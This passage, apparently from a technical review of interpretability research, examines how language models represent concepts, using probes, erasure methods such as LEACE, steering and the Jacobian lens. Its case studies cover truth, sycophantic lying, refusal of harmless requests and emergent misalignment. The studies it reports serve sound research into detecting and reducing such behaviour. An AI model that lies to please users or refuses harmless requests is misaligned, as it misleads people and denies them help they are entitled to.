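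Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. But the 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and use different standards. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons to have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning.

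Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. With a loose enough standard, an investigator can nearly always find something a neuron's triggers share. A stricter test would have someone predict from the description alone which new texts activate the neuron. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and has promised a technical paper. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision of the essay clarifies that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

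Other work supports a weaker claim, that a few neurons can account for much of what a model does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, that do most of the layer's work in addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%.

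*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several concepts. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Two concepts stored along the diagonals of a plane would each activate both of its axes, so two neurons aligned with the axes would be polysemantic even though there are as many dimensions as concepts. The residual stream can also be in superposition when most neurons represent one concept. Llama-3.1-8B has about 14,000 neurons in each of 32 layers, all writing to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Even if each of those roughly 450,000 neurons represented a different concept, their output directions would still interfere with one another.

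Clean neurons would nevertheless change how researchers interpret a direction. Cammarata regards "deception" as a useful starting point but expects it to break down into many smaller mechanisms. A deception direction would then be a weighted sum of many neurons' output directions, and a researcher could explain its cosine similarity with a falsehood direction by listing the neurons that contribute to both. The model's weights fix each neuron's output direction, so it has no sampling error and needs no contrast set. Researchers would still have to run the model on many texts to find out what each neuron responds to.

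Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that a neuron's role can depend on which other neurons are active with it, so a list of individual meanings may leave out what they do together. Goodfire does not seem to expect neurons to replace other units everywhere. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Thinking in Silico* that the neuron layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he predicted that researchers would use subspace methods for the residual stream.

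## Testing whether two directions do separate work

Two perpendicular directions can influence each other one layer later, so the angle between them does not show whether the model uses them independently. The weakest direct test checks whether a probe for one concept also detects the other. Stronger tests change the activations and measure the effects.

### Why an angle cannot settle the question

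Let u and v be perpendicular, and let v have length 1. Removing v from an activation x gives x − v(v·x), and the reading along u is then

u·x − (u·v)(v·x) = u·x

because u·v is 0. The removal leaves u untouched, but only at that layer.

Suppose a network's activations have two numbers, the first measuring concept A and the second concept B. The next layer has one neuron, which adds the two numbers, subtracts 3, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The layer then adds this output to the second number. If the activation is (2, 3), the neuron outputs 2 and the activation becomes (2, 5). If we first remove A by setting the first number to 0, the activation is (0, 3), the neuron outputs 0, and B stays at 3 instead of rising to 5.

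With (2, 0.5), the neuron outputs 0 whether or not we remove A, so B does not change. A linear layer could also mix A into B, but removing A would then change B by the same multiple of A's strength in every text. Here the dependence appears only when both concepts are strong, so someone who tested only texts with little of B would miss it.

A right angle is not necessary for independence either. Braun gives the usual rule, that one can change two features independently only if their directions are perpendicular, but this assumes that the model reads each concept along the same vector that stores it. In the earlier example, the storage directions for "cat" and "happy" were (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the readout directions were (1, −1) and (0, 1). Adding (1, 0) raises the "cat" reading by 1 and does not change the "happy" reading, even though the storage directions are only 45 degrees apart.

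Two directions can have similar effects even when the angle between them is wide. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites a study that steered models with vectors for doubtful or scrutinising personas. These vectors reduced sycophancy 68 to 98% as much as a vector made for that purpose, although the persona and sycophancy directions were largely independent geometrically.

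Angles between directions are more informative if the rest of the model is close to linear. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) shows that, in a linear setting, when features are nearly perpendicular, intervening on one of them distorts the output only by a limited amount.

### Transfer

To test transfer, we train a probe to separate lies from honest answers and then use it, without retraining, to score true and false statements. A high AUROC means the probe also tends to score false statements above true ones. We then train a probe on true and false statements and test it on lies and honest answers, since the result can differ. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Baez and colleagues used this kind of test, with both probes and steering vectors, to separate sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions.

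Testing whether a probe transfers adds little to measuring a well-chosen angle. On balanced data, the Mahalanobis cosine with a good reference probe predicts the AUROC almost exactly. Failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction, as with the narrow truth probes that missed sycophantic lies. Successful transfer does not establish one either, because a hostility probe will seem to detect falsehood in any dataset where false statements tend to be hostile.

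### Erasure

A stronger test removes concept A from the activations and checks whether a new probe can still read concept B. The older method for this is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Replace every activation x with x − w(w·x), so that this classifier no longer works.
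3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

One round of training a classifier and removing its direction is rarely enough. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the group averages differed by (1, 0), and the best classifier used the direction (1, −0.8) and was 80% accurate. Removing that direction leaves part of the difference between the averages, so a second classifier is still 59% accurate. A second round would remove the rest of the difference, but because the activations have only two dimensions, nothing would be left of them.

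Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of erasure to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. However, this kind of erasure only guarantees that linear probes fail, and a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that the repeated rounds were unnecessary. A single projection that removed only the difference between the group averages hid gender about as well as 35 rounds had, and it disturbed the other relations between words less.

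Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one step can be enough. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activation. Many edits achieve this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W whitens the data, giving them equal variance in every direction. P projects onto the whitened difference between the groups, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a concept that is either present or absent, with δ as the difference in means and Σ as the covariance of the activations, the formula becomes

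r(x) = x − δ (w·(x − μ)) / (w·δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ

LEACE thus measures the concept along the Fisher direction w, which Pahde and colleagues call the filter, and subtracts it along the difference in means δ, which they call the pattern. If an activation in the two-dimensional example differs from the average by (y₁, y₂), LEACE changes that difference to (0.8y₂, y₂), while projecting out (1, 0) changes it to (0, y₂). Both edits hide the concept, but LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second, so its mean squared change is about half as large (0.61 compared with 1.25). *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are the same when the data have a mean of zero and are white.

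The choice of eraser can change how much a model appears to rely on a concept. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and measured its error at predicting text, in bits per byte. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a cruder eraser that also prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the error at 0.69. The model clearly relies on part-of-speech information, but the cruder eraser would have exaggerated how much.

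### When a concept stays readable after erasure

If B is as readable as before, the model holds information about B outside what we removed. If B becomes harder to read, the two concepts may share a direction or merely occur together in the collection.

Suppose that 80% of false statements and 30% of true ones are hostile, and that we want to erase falsehood but keep hostility. Let h and n be the average activations of hostile and non-hostile texts after erasure. If no linear probe can detect falsehood among the hostile texts, the false and true ones there must share the average h, and likewise for n. The averages over the whole collection are then

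false: 0.8h + 0.2n  true: 0.3h + 0.7n

These differ by 0.5(h − n). To hide falsehood across the whole collection, we have to make that difference zero, so h must equal n, which makes hostility unreadable too. Alternatively, we can keep hostility readable and leave falsehood readable within the hostile texts, the non-hostile texts or both.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict arises for any two associated yes-or-no labels. They also found it in chest X-ray data, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After LEACE, detecting tubes across all the images worked less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, a classifier could still detect the tubes. The experiments used image models, but the proof does not depend on the kind of data.

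A contrast set with equal numbers of all four combinations avoids the conflict. If the data is unbalanced, we can instead compute the AUROC within each group. We should also test the probe on new texts, because LEACE guarantees that a fully trained logistic probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* used controlled data of this kind, independently varying whether the user's claim was correct and whether the answer contained praise. For each of three behaviours (sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise), the researchers combined the difference-in-means vectors from their datasets into a subspace and projected it out. In later layers, the AUROC for detecting a behaviour fell sharply only when they removed that behaviour's own subspace. In early layers, removing the subspace for either kind of agreement made the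 other kind harder to detect.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers scored the edited activations at the same layer with the original direction for the other behaviour. This is equivalent to scoring the unedited activations with the part of that direction outside the removed subspace. The test therefore shows that this part still separates the examples, but it does not measure what later layers do.

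### Steering both behaviours

To find out whether the directions affect behaviour separately, we add each one to the activations and measure both behaviours every time. The four results form a two-by-two table. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* has the numbers for one on 2,451 questions in which a user suggests an answer, often a popular misconception. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with a false suggestion in 49.8% of cases and with a true one in 6.2%. Steering at layer 46 changed these rates by the following percentage points:

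| Direction added | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Genuine agreement | +0.9 | +2.9 |

The two rows are not roughly proportional, as they would be if both directions acted on one general tendency to agree. Subtracting the sycophantic direction also lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by only 0.2. The effects are small, though. If the answers in each condition were independent, the standard error of a change in sycophantic agreement would be about 1.4 points. The 0.9-point change could then be chance, and the 2.9-point change is only about twice the standard error. The true standard error is probably smaller because every condition used the same questions.

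The study's main experiment, on arithmetic and simple facts, had much larger effects. Averaged across layers, adding the sycophantic direction to Qwen3-30B changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 points and no other behaviour by more than about 1 point. However, the unsteered model already agreed with every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones, so adding the sycophantic direction could not raise genuine agreement, and subtracting the genuine direction could hardly lower sycophantic agreement. A single direction for agreement in general would have produced the same selective pattern. The experiment does show that the sycophantic direction doesn't just make the model answer wrongly, since genuine agreement would then have fallen. The smaller effects in the table are better evidence of separation, because both rates could rise or fall there.

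A good table therefore needs behaviours whose rates before steering are away from 0 and 100%, and steering strengths that give each direction a similar effect on its intended behaviour. Otherwise, one direction may look more selective only because it was steered more weakly.

### Representational independence

Steering shows what happens to the output, but two directions can also interact inside the model without a visible effect on the behaviours we measure. Representational independence covers this case. Write x for the activation at some layer in an ordinary run, and x₋ᵥ for the activation there when we remove v at that layer and all earlier ones. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer under study,

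cos(x, u) = cos(x₋ᵥ, u) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵤ, v)

Removing either direction must leave the other equally present, including after any nonlinear mixing.

Exact equality is too much to expect from a real model. Even without mixing, removing v shortens the activation, which slightly raises its cosine with u. If v accounts for 1% of the activation's squared length, the cosine rises by about 0.5%. A practical test would compare the observed change with the change from removing random directions of similar importance.

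Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular refusal-related directions affected each other in later layers. They also found several representationally independent refusal-related directions, and cones of such directions. A cone consists of all the vectors that can be made by adding non-negative multiples of a few basic directions. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, found cones for truth as well. Intervening with these cones reliably flipped models' responses to factual statements and preserved unrelated behaviour.

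Cones make every test so far harder to interpret. Two perpendicular directions from one cone can both control the same behaviour, and even representationally independent directions may produce the same outcome in different ways. Passing these tests is therefore evidence that two directions act through separate mechanisms, but those mechanisms may not correspond to separate concepts.

### The Jacobian lens

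We can also define directions by their effects from the start. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this at Anthropic with a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would change the last layer's activation, either for the same token or for a later one. The lens averages these matrices over token positions, over all the later positions each one can affect, and over 1,000 prompts:

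J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

Computing J requires memory for gradients as well as for the model. Multiplying the vocabulary's token vectors by J gives one direction per token at each layer. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later.

We can multiply any two concept directions by J and compare the results. In the toy network, suppose the neuron is active for half the inputs. On average, a small increase in A then changes the next layer by (1, 0.5) per unit, and a small increase in B changes it by (0, 1.5) per unit. A and B are perpendicular, but their average effects have a cosine of 0.45.

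Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to split ordinary concept vectors, extracted with the "Tell me about" prompt described earlier, into two parts. The first part approximates the vector as a sum of 16 lens directions with non-negative weights, and the second is the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped the model's choice for another item in the activations at every token position. Swapping the first parts of the two concept vectors put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the second parts, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%. The lens selects directions for their effect on output words, so some advantage in a naming task is unsurprising. But swapping the first parts also worked better when the concept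 was an unstated step towards an answer, such as the country in a question about its capital. Those swaps succeeded in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the second parts.

The cosine between two whole concept vectors can therefore be a poor measure of how similarly they affect the model's reports. If their first parts were identical and their second parts perpendicular, the cosine would be only about 0.07, although the vectors would have nearly the same effect on those reports. If the first parts were perpendicular and the second parts identical, the cosine would be about 0.93.

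The language experiment shows that a direction's function can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the amounts of the "Spanish" and "French" lens directions in the activations for the question. The model then answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and "Victor Hugo" instead of "Gabriel García Márquez" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected inserted French sentences. "Spanish" was about equally visible through the lens in all these tasks, and the pattern held across eight passages. A researcher who tested only how the model continued a text would have concluded that the direction had no effect.

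The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and averaging can cancel an effect that is positive in some contexts and negative in others. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours coherent features, roughly those that later layers amplify consistently. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, reports a successful replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer regards the lens directions as approximations and expects their errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Removing such a direction would delete only part of its concept.

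### What the tests can miss

Transfer and erasure can detect information that the model never uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. A probe could read gender from it perfectly, yet the neuron would have no effect on the output.

Some interventions can fail in the same situation. Suppose that the idle neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and that a second number, which the model does use, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" is then (−2, −1) and "the woman" is (2, −1). Copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the second activation to the first gives (0, 1), which is plural, so the model writes "are" after "the man". The intervention itself created this apparent link between gender and the verb. Sutter and colleagues found such parasite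 features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using distributed alignment search. Adding the idle neuron's own direction would have exposed the problem, because the model's output would not have changed.

Backup mechanisms create the opposite error, making a direction seem unimportant because another part of the model replaces it. If we erase falsehood at one layer, later layers may work it out again from other tokens. Lie detection would then survive, and we might wrongly conclude that it doesn't depend on falsehood. Similarly, in the naming experiment, the second part of the concept vector had a small effect, which vanished when Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant lens directions at their original values. Later layers had apparently been rebuilding the concept along those directions. Erasing at every layer helps, but Belrose and colleagues warn that erasers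 fitted separately to the unedited model may fail when used together, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. They therefore fit and apply the erasers one layer at a time.

Steering and erasure can also push activations outside their normal range. A large enough vector in almost any direction will disrupt the output, so a fall in both behaviours may only mean that the model has stopped working properly. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) controls for this by adding random vectors of the same length. This control is somewhat lenient because random vectors point mostly along dimensions in which activations hardly vary, and the model may be less sensitive to those dimensions. A stricter control would add differences between randomly chosen pairs of real activations, scaled to the same length. Even a small push can give a misleading result if it activates a dormant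 direction, which stays at zero on ordinary text but changes the output when set to another value. Checking that the edited readings stay within the range seen in ordinary text would detect this.

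## What has been found for truth, sycophancy and other concepts

In most published comparisons, related concepts have partly overlapping directions, and the amount of overlap depends on the model, layer and training run. The most detailed comparison concerns truth. In one chat model, probes for several kinds of factual truth were almost interchangeable but hardly detected lies told to please the user.

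### One truth direction or many

Marks and Tegmark's experiments suggested that models represent truth along a single direction. Later results conflicted, as Ying and colleagues recount in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, and Azizian and colleagues (2025) found that truth directions from different tasks were nearly perpendicular. But Bürger and colleagues (2024) could explain the failures on negation with a two-dimensional truth subspace, and Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on more than 40 datasets and found that it transferred reliably.

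Ying and colleagues propose that both sides are right, because a model can have general and more specific truth directions at the same time. A probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up a mixture of these, so how well it transfers to other kinds does not show which directions the model has.

To test this, the researchers built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. The first four have about 1,200 statements each, half of them false. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions, each labelled as wrong or not wrong.

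Two more datasets cover lying. For sycophantic lying, the model first answered science and maths questions by itself. It was then asked the same questions again, with the biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. The model lied sycophantically if it gave up its own answer for the expert's. Each lie has a matching honest case with the same question and biography, in which the expert favours the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot tell them apart by detecting agreement.

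The prompts in the expectation-inverted dataset instruct the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies in this dataset because they go against that instruction.

The main experiments used logistic-regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B, at layer 33 of 80. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and other settings to maximise transfer among the five kinds of truth, which favours those kinds in any comparison with lying.

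### Which truth probes transfer

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. The probes also transferred well among the five kinds of truth, with an AUROC that reached 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The Mahalanobis cosines between the probes predicted this pattern almost perfectly.

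A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing its sign would raise the score to 0.72, so the probe does carry information about truth. Because the "lies" in its training data were true statements, it had partly learned a direction for literal truth in reverse. The truth probes scored near 0.5 on expectation-inverted lying, which is harder to explain, since a probe that tracked literal truth in every context would score near 0. The request to be dishonest therefore seems to change how the model represents the statements themselves.

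A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best single probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, but this is a weak claim in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose true and false statements differ only along (1, 0) in one dataset and only along (0, 1) in another. The direction (1, 1) would separate true from false in both, even though the two datasets have nothing in common and a probe trained on either would score 0.5 on the other. Ying and colleagues found this pattern of scores for sycophantic lying.

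The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of a shared representation, because a probe trained on only one dataset cannot combine directions from several.

### Erasing general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues then looked for both kinds of direction with a two-stage version of iterative nullspace projection. They first trained probes on all the domains together, and five rounds gave five perpendicular directions that worked in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a benchmark in which a model lies about insider trading. Next, they removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.

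In the second stage, the researchers repeated the procedure on each domain separately. The resulting directions remained accurate on their own domain but were close to chance on the others, so each domain has some information of its own. Part of that information may be about the dataset, however, because a probe can still use quirks such as the wording of one dataset's false statements after everything shared is removed. The researchers varied how they negated statements to reduce this risk.

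They also used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time, and found directions shared by some kinds but not all. Probes retrained on another kind still classified their own data perfectly but fell to chance on the erased kind. They transferred to some of the remaining kinds and failed on others. In a model fitted to these results, most of the structure lay in subspaces shared by three to six kinds of truth. That range is only a rough guide, because the fit penalised the total number of dimensions, which favours widely shared subspaces.

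### Steering with truth directions

In the steering experiment, Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the gap between their log-probabilities. Steering with specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, raising the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5%. Steering with the general direction narrowed the gap by 0.07, lowering those odds by about 7%.

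The specific directions did better, but all the effects are small and the comparison included no random directions. The questions also favoured the specific directions, because most of them came from factual datasets, while the general direction had to cover sycophancy as well. Ying and colleagues give this as a likely reason for the difference. The sycophancy direction lowered performance even more than the general one. If that effect is real, sycophancy and factual knowledge are not fully separate in this model, even though probes for one transfer poorly to the other.

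The specific directions that were effective mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. A general direction may therefore be useful for detecting falsehoods but not a good way to prevent them.

### Does the geometry explain why chat models are sycophantic?

A chat model is a base model given further training, called post-training, to make it a useful assistant. Probes for the four non-ethical kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version, where the directions for truth and sycophantic lying were also further apart. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why earlier studies found chat models to be more sycophantic than base models.

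The evidence for this explanation is thin. Post-training changes many things at once, so it could have shifted the geometry and increased sycophancy separately. The AUROC also does not show whether the model uses the truth direction when it agrees or disagrees. The chat model was not very sycophantic and gave in to the expert on only 8.5% of the questions. Connecting geometry with behaviour would require at least the base model's rate on the same questions.

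The shift in geometry is also less robust than it looks from the Llama figures. In two Qwen models, it appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights more strongly. The penalty affects which direction a probe finds, so some of the difference between base and chat models may come from how the probes were fitted.

A better test would measure both the angle and the rate of sycophancy at many points during post-training. An even better test would be to move the chat model's directions back towards their positions in the base model and see whether the rate of sycophancy falls.

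### Kinds of sycophancy

Ying and colleagues' sycophantic and honest cases differ in whether the answer the model agrees with is its own. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* similarly compared agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones. For each behaviour, it computed difference-in-means directions on nine datasets and took the main direction they shared. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat from layer 30. The study found a similar pattern in four other models.

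The cosine of 0.99 is also a rough check on noise, because the same procedure would be unlikely to give such a high value if the estimates were poor. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the drop at layer 25, unless the later estimates are much worse.

A cosine near 0 does not mean that the model has stopped representing agreement in general. Both directions stand for agreement, and they differ in whether the claim is true. Their sum therefore mostly reflects agreement, and their difference mostly reflects the truth of the claim. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine c, the lengths of the sum and the difference have the ratio

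√((1 + c) / (1 − c))

This is about 14 when c is 0.99 and 1.07 when c is 0.07. The signal for agreement could have stayed as strong as before while the signal for truth grew to match it.

The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement at every layer. This is less surprising, since praise adds words to the answer, while the two kinds of agreement can have identical wording.

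The steering results described earlier support the separation, but it was less clean in other settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 39 percentage points on average and the rate of another behaviour by up to 8 points. The study also used a benchmark in which a user presses a false belief over several turns. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. The two directions had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, increasing it by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

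Sycophantic agreement may itself divide further. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In their conversations, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral, and the user pushes back. They recorded whether the model then gave in, and collected 500 examples of each outcome for facts and for opinions. The results differed sharply between two models:

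| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact probe tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Fact probe tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, steering agreed with the AUROCs in the first four rows, and either vector worked well on both kinds of sycophancy. In Llama, the facts vector changed the rate of giving in on facts by 22 percentage points, and the opinions vector changed it by 11. The opinions vector changed the rate of giving in on opinions by 59 points, and the facts vector changed it by 19. So although the vectors were almost perpendicular, each had about a third to a half of the matching vector's effect on the other kind of sycophancy. The comparison slightly favours the matching vectors, because Baez and colleagues chose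 the layer where those worked best.

Another experiment compared applying the two vectors separately with applying a single combined vector to reduce sycophancy in Llama. The lowest sycophancy rate reached on opinions was 7% with separate vectors and 14% with the combined one. On facts, the lowest rates were 9% and 11%. Some of the advantage of separate vectors may come from having two strengths to adjust instead of one.

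Sycophancy therefore has one direction in some models and two in others. A result from Gemma would have misled someone trying to reduce sycophancy in Llama.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, so a contrast set of harmful and harmless requests can easily mix up the request's harmfulness with the model's refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by using requests that models handle wrongly. These are harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, perhaps because of a word such as "kill" in a question about turning off the lights.

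Zhao and colleagues computed the average activation for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average was closer to the model's mistakes, which were harmless requests it refused and harmful requests it accepted. At the last token of the request, the refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless average. At the last token before the reply, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn, they were closer to the refused average. The accepted harmful requests showed the reverse pattern. So the refusal signal seems to form largely at the markers. Consistent with this, Llama 3 8B refused 96% of harmful requests with the markers and 59% without them.

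Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the markers. In Llama 2, the two had an average cosine of about 0.1. This is hard to interpret because it is about six times the random baseline, but the choice of token alone can change a direction a lot, even for a single concept. They call 0.1 low because refused requests have an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, but that figure compares activations with a direction, not two directions.

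Zhao and colleagues' steering test is much stronger. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone cannot distinguish the two. They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

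If the two directions had been versions of the same one, they would have pushed the answer the same way. The refusal direction may represent little more than a tendency to begin the reply with words such as "No" or "Sorry", which fits its position just before the reply.

### Moral foundations

The evidence on moral concepts comes almost entirely from the angles between their directions. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into six groups: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each group on 32 pairs of sentences, with one moral and one neutral sentence in each pair. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the average cosine between the six probes was 0.26 at layer 7.

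For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes in the same way on unrelated concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). Their average cosine was 0.013. When six non-moral concepts shared one set of neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from a shared baseline alone. The moral probes had separate neutral sentences, so a shared baseline does not explain their average of 0.26.

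The comparison shows that the six foundations share something, but not that it is morality. The non-moral concepts were as different from one another as tense and topic, so there was little reason for their directions to overlap. Six emotions or six kinds of danger would make a fairer comparison. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared component could be emotional charge, but did not run a control for it.

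The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. A permutation test on the probes gave no evidence of this grouping, with p-values between 0.40 and 0.80. But with only six concepts, the test could not have given a p-value below 0.1.

A larger problem is that the directions in OLMo-2 7B depended more on the dataset than on the moral foundation. Directions from a separately written set of moral scenarios had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the original directions for the same foundations. Within the original dataset, directions for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 under the same formula. Noise probably explains some of this, because the new set had only five scenarios per foundation.

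Reblitz-Richardson also removed and added some of the directions and saw the model's continuations change, but without random directions for comparison.

### Directions for misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that different fine-tunings converge on a similar direction for emergent misalignment. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about how generally this holds.

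In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each, they computed a difference-in-means direction from misaligned and aligned answers. After whitening, the directions for code and medicine had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12.

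The split-half reliability of each direction was about 0.98, but repeating the fine-tuning on code with different random seeds gave directions with cosines of only 0.75 to 0.84. A split-half test cannot detect this variation because both halves come from the same trained model. Even so, 0.27 is far below the baseline from different seeds.

The choice of cosine mattered a great deal. For finance and sports, the ordinary cosine was 0.57, and whitening reduced it to 0.04.

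Drake and Eberstadt also tested one pair by intervention. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 21% of the time. Projecting out its own direction in the most effective layers reduced this to 10%. Projecting out the direction from insecure code or a random direction did not have this effect.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found much more overlap in three published versions of Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on the same three kinds of bad advice. The shifts that fine-tuning caused in the model's activations agreed at 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Random adapters are a weak baseline because they were not trained on any text. Fine-tuning on good advice in the same three areas might also produce similar shifts.

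The studies differ in model size and training method, but they probably disagree mainly because they measured different things. A shift caused by fine-tuning includes everything the training changed, such as tone and length. Drake and Eberstadt compared misaligned with aligned answers, which removes much of what the two kinds of answer share, and then whitened the result. Length can distort results in this area. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once.

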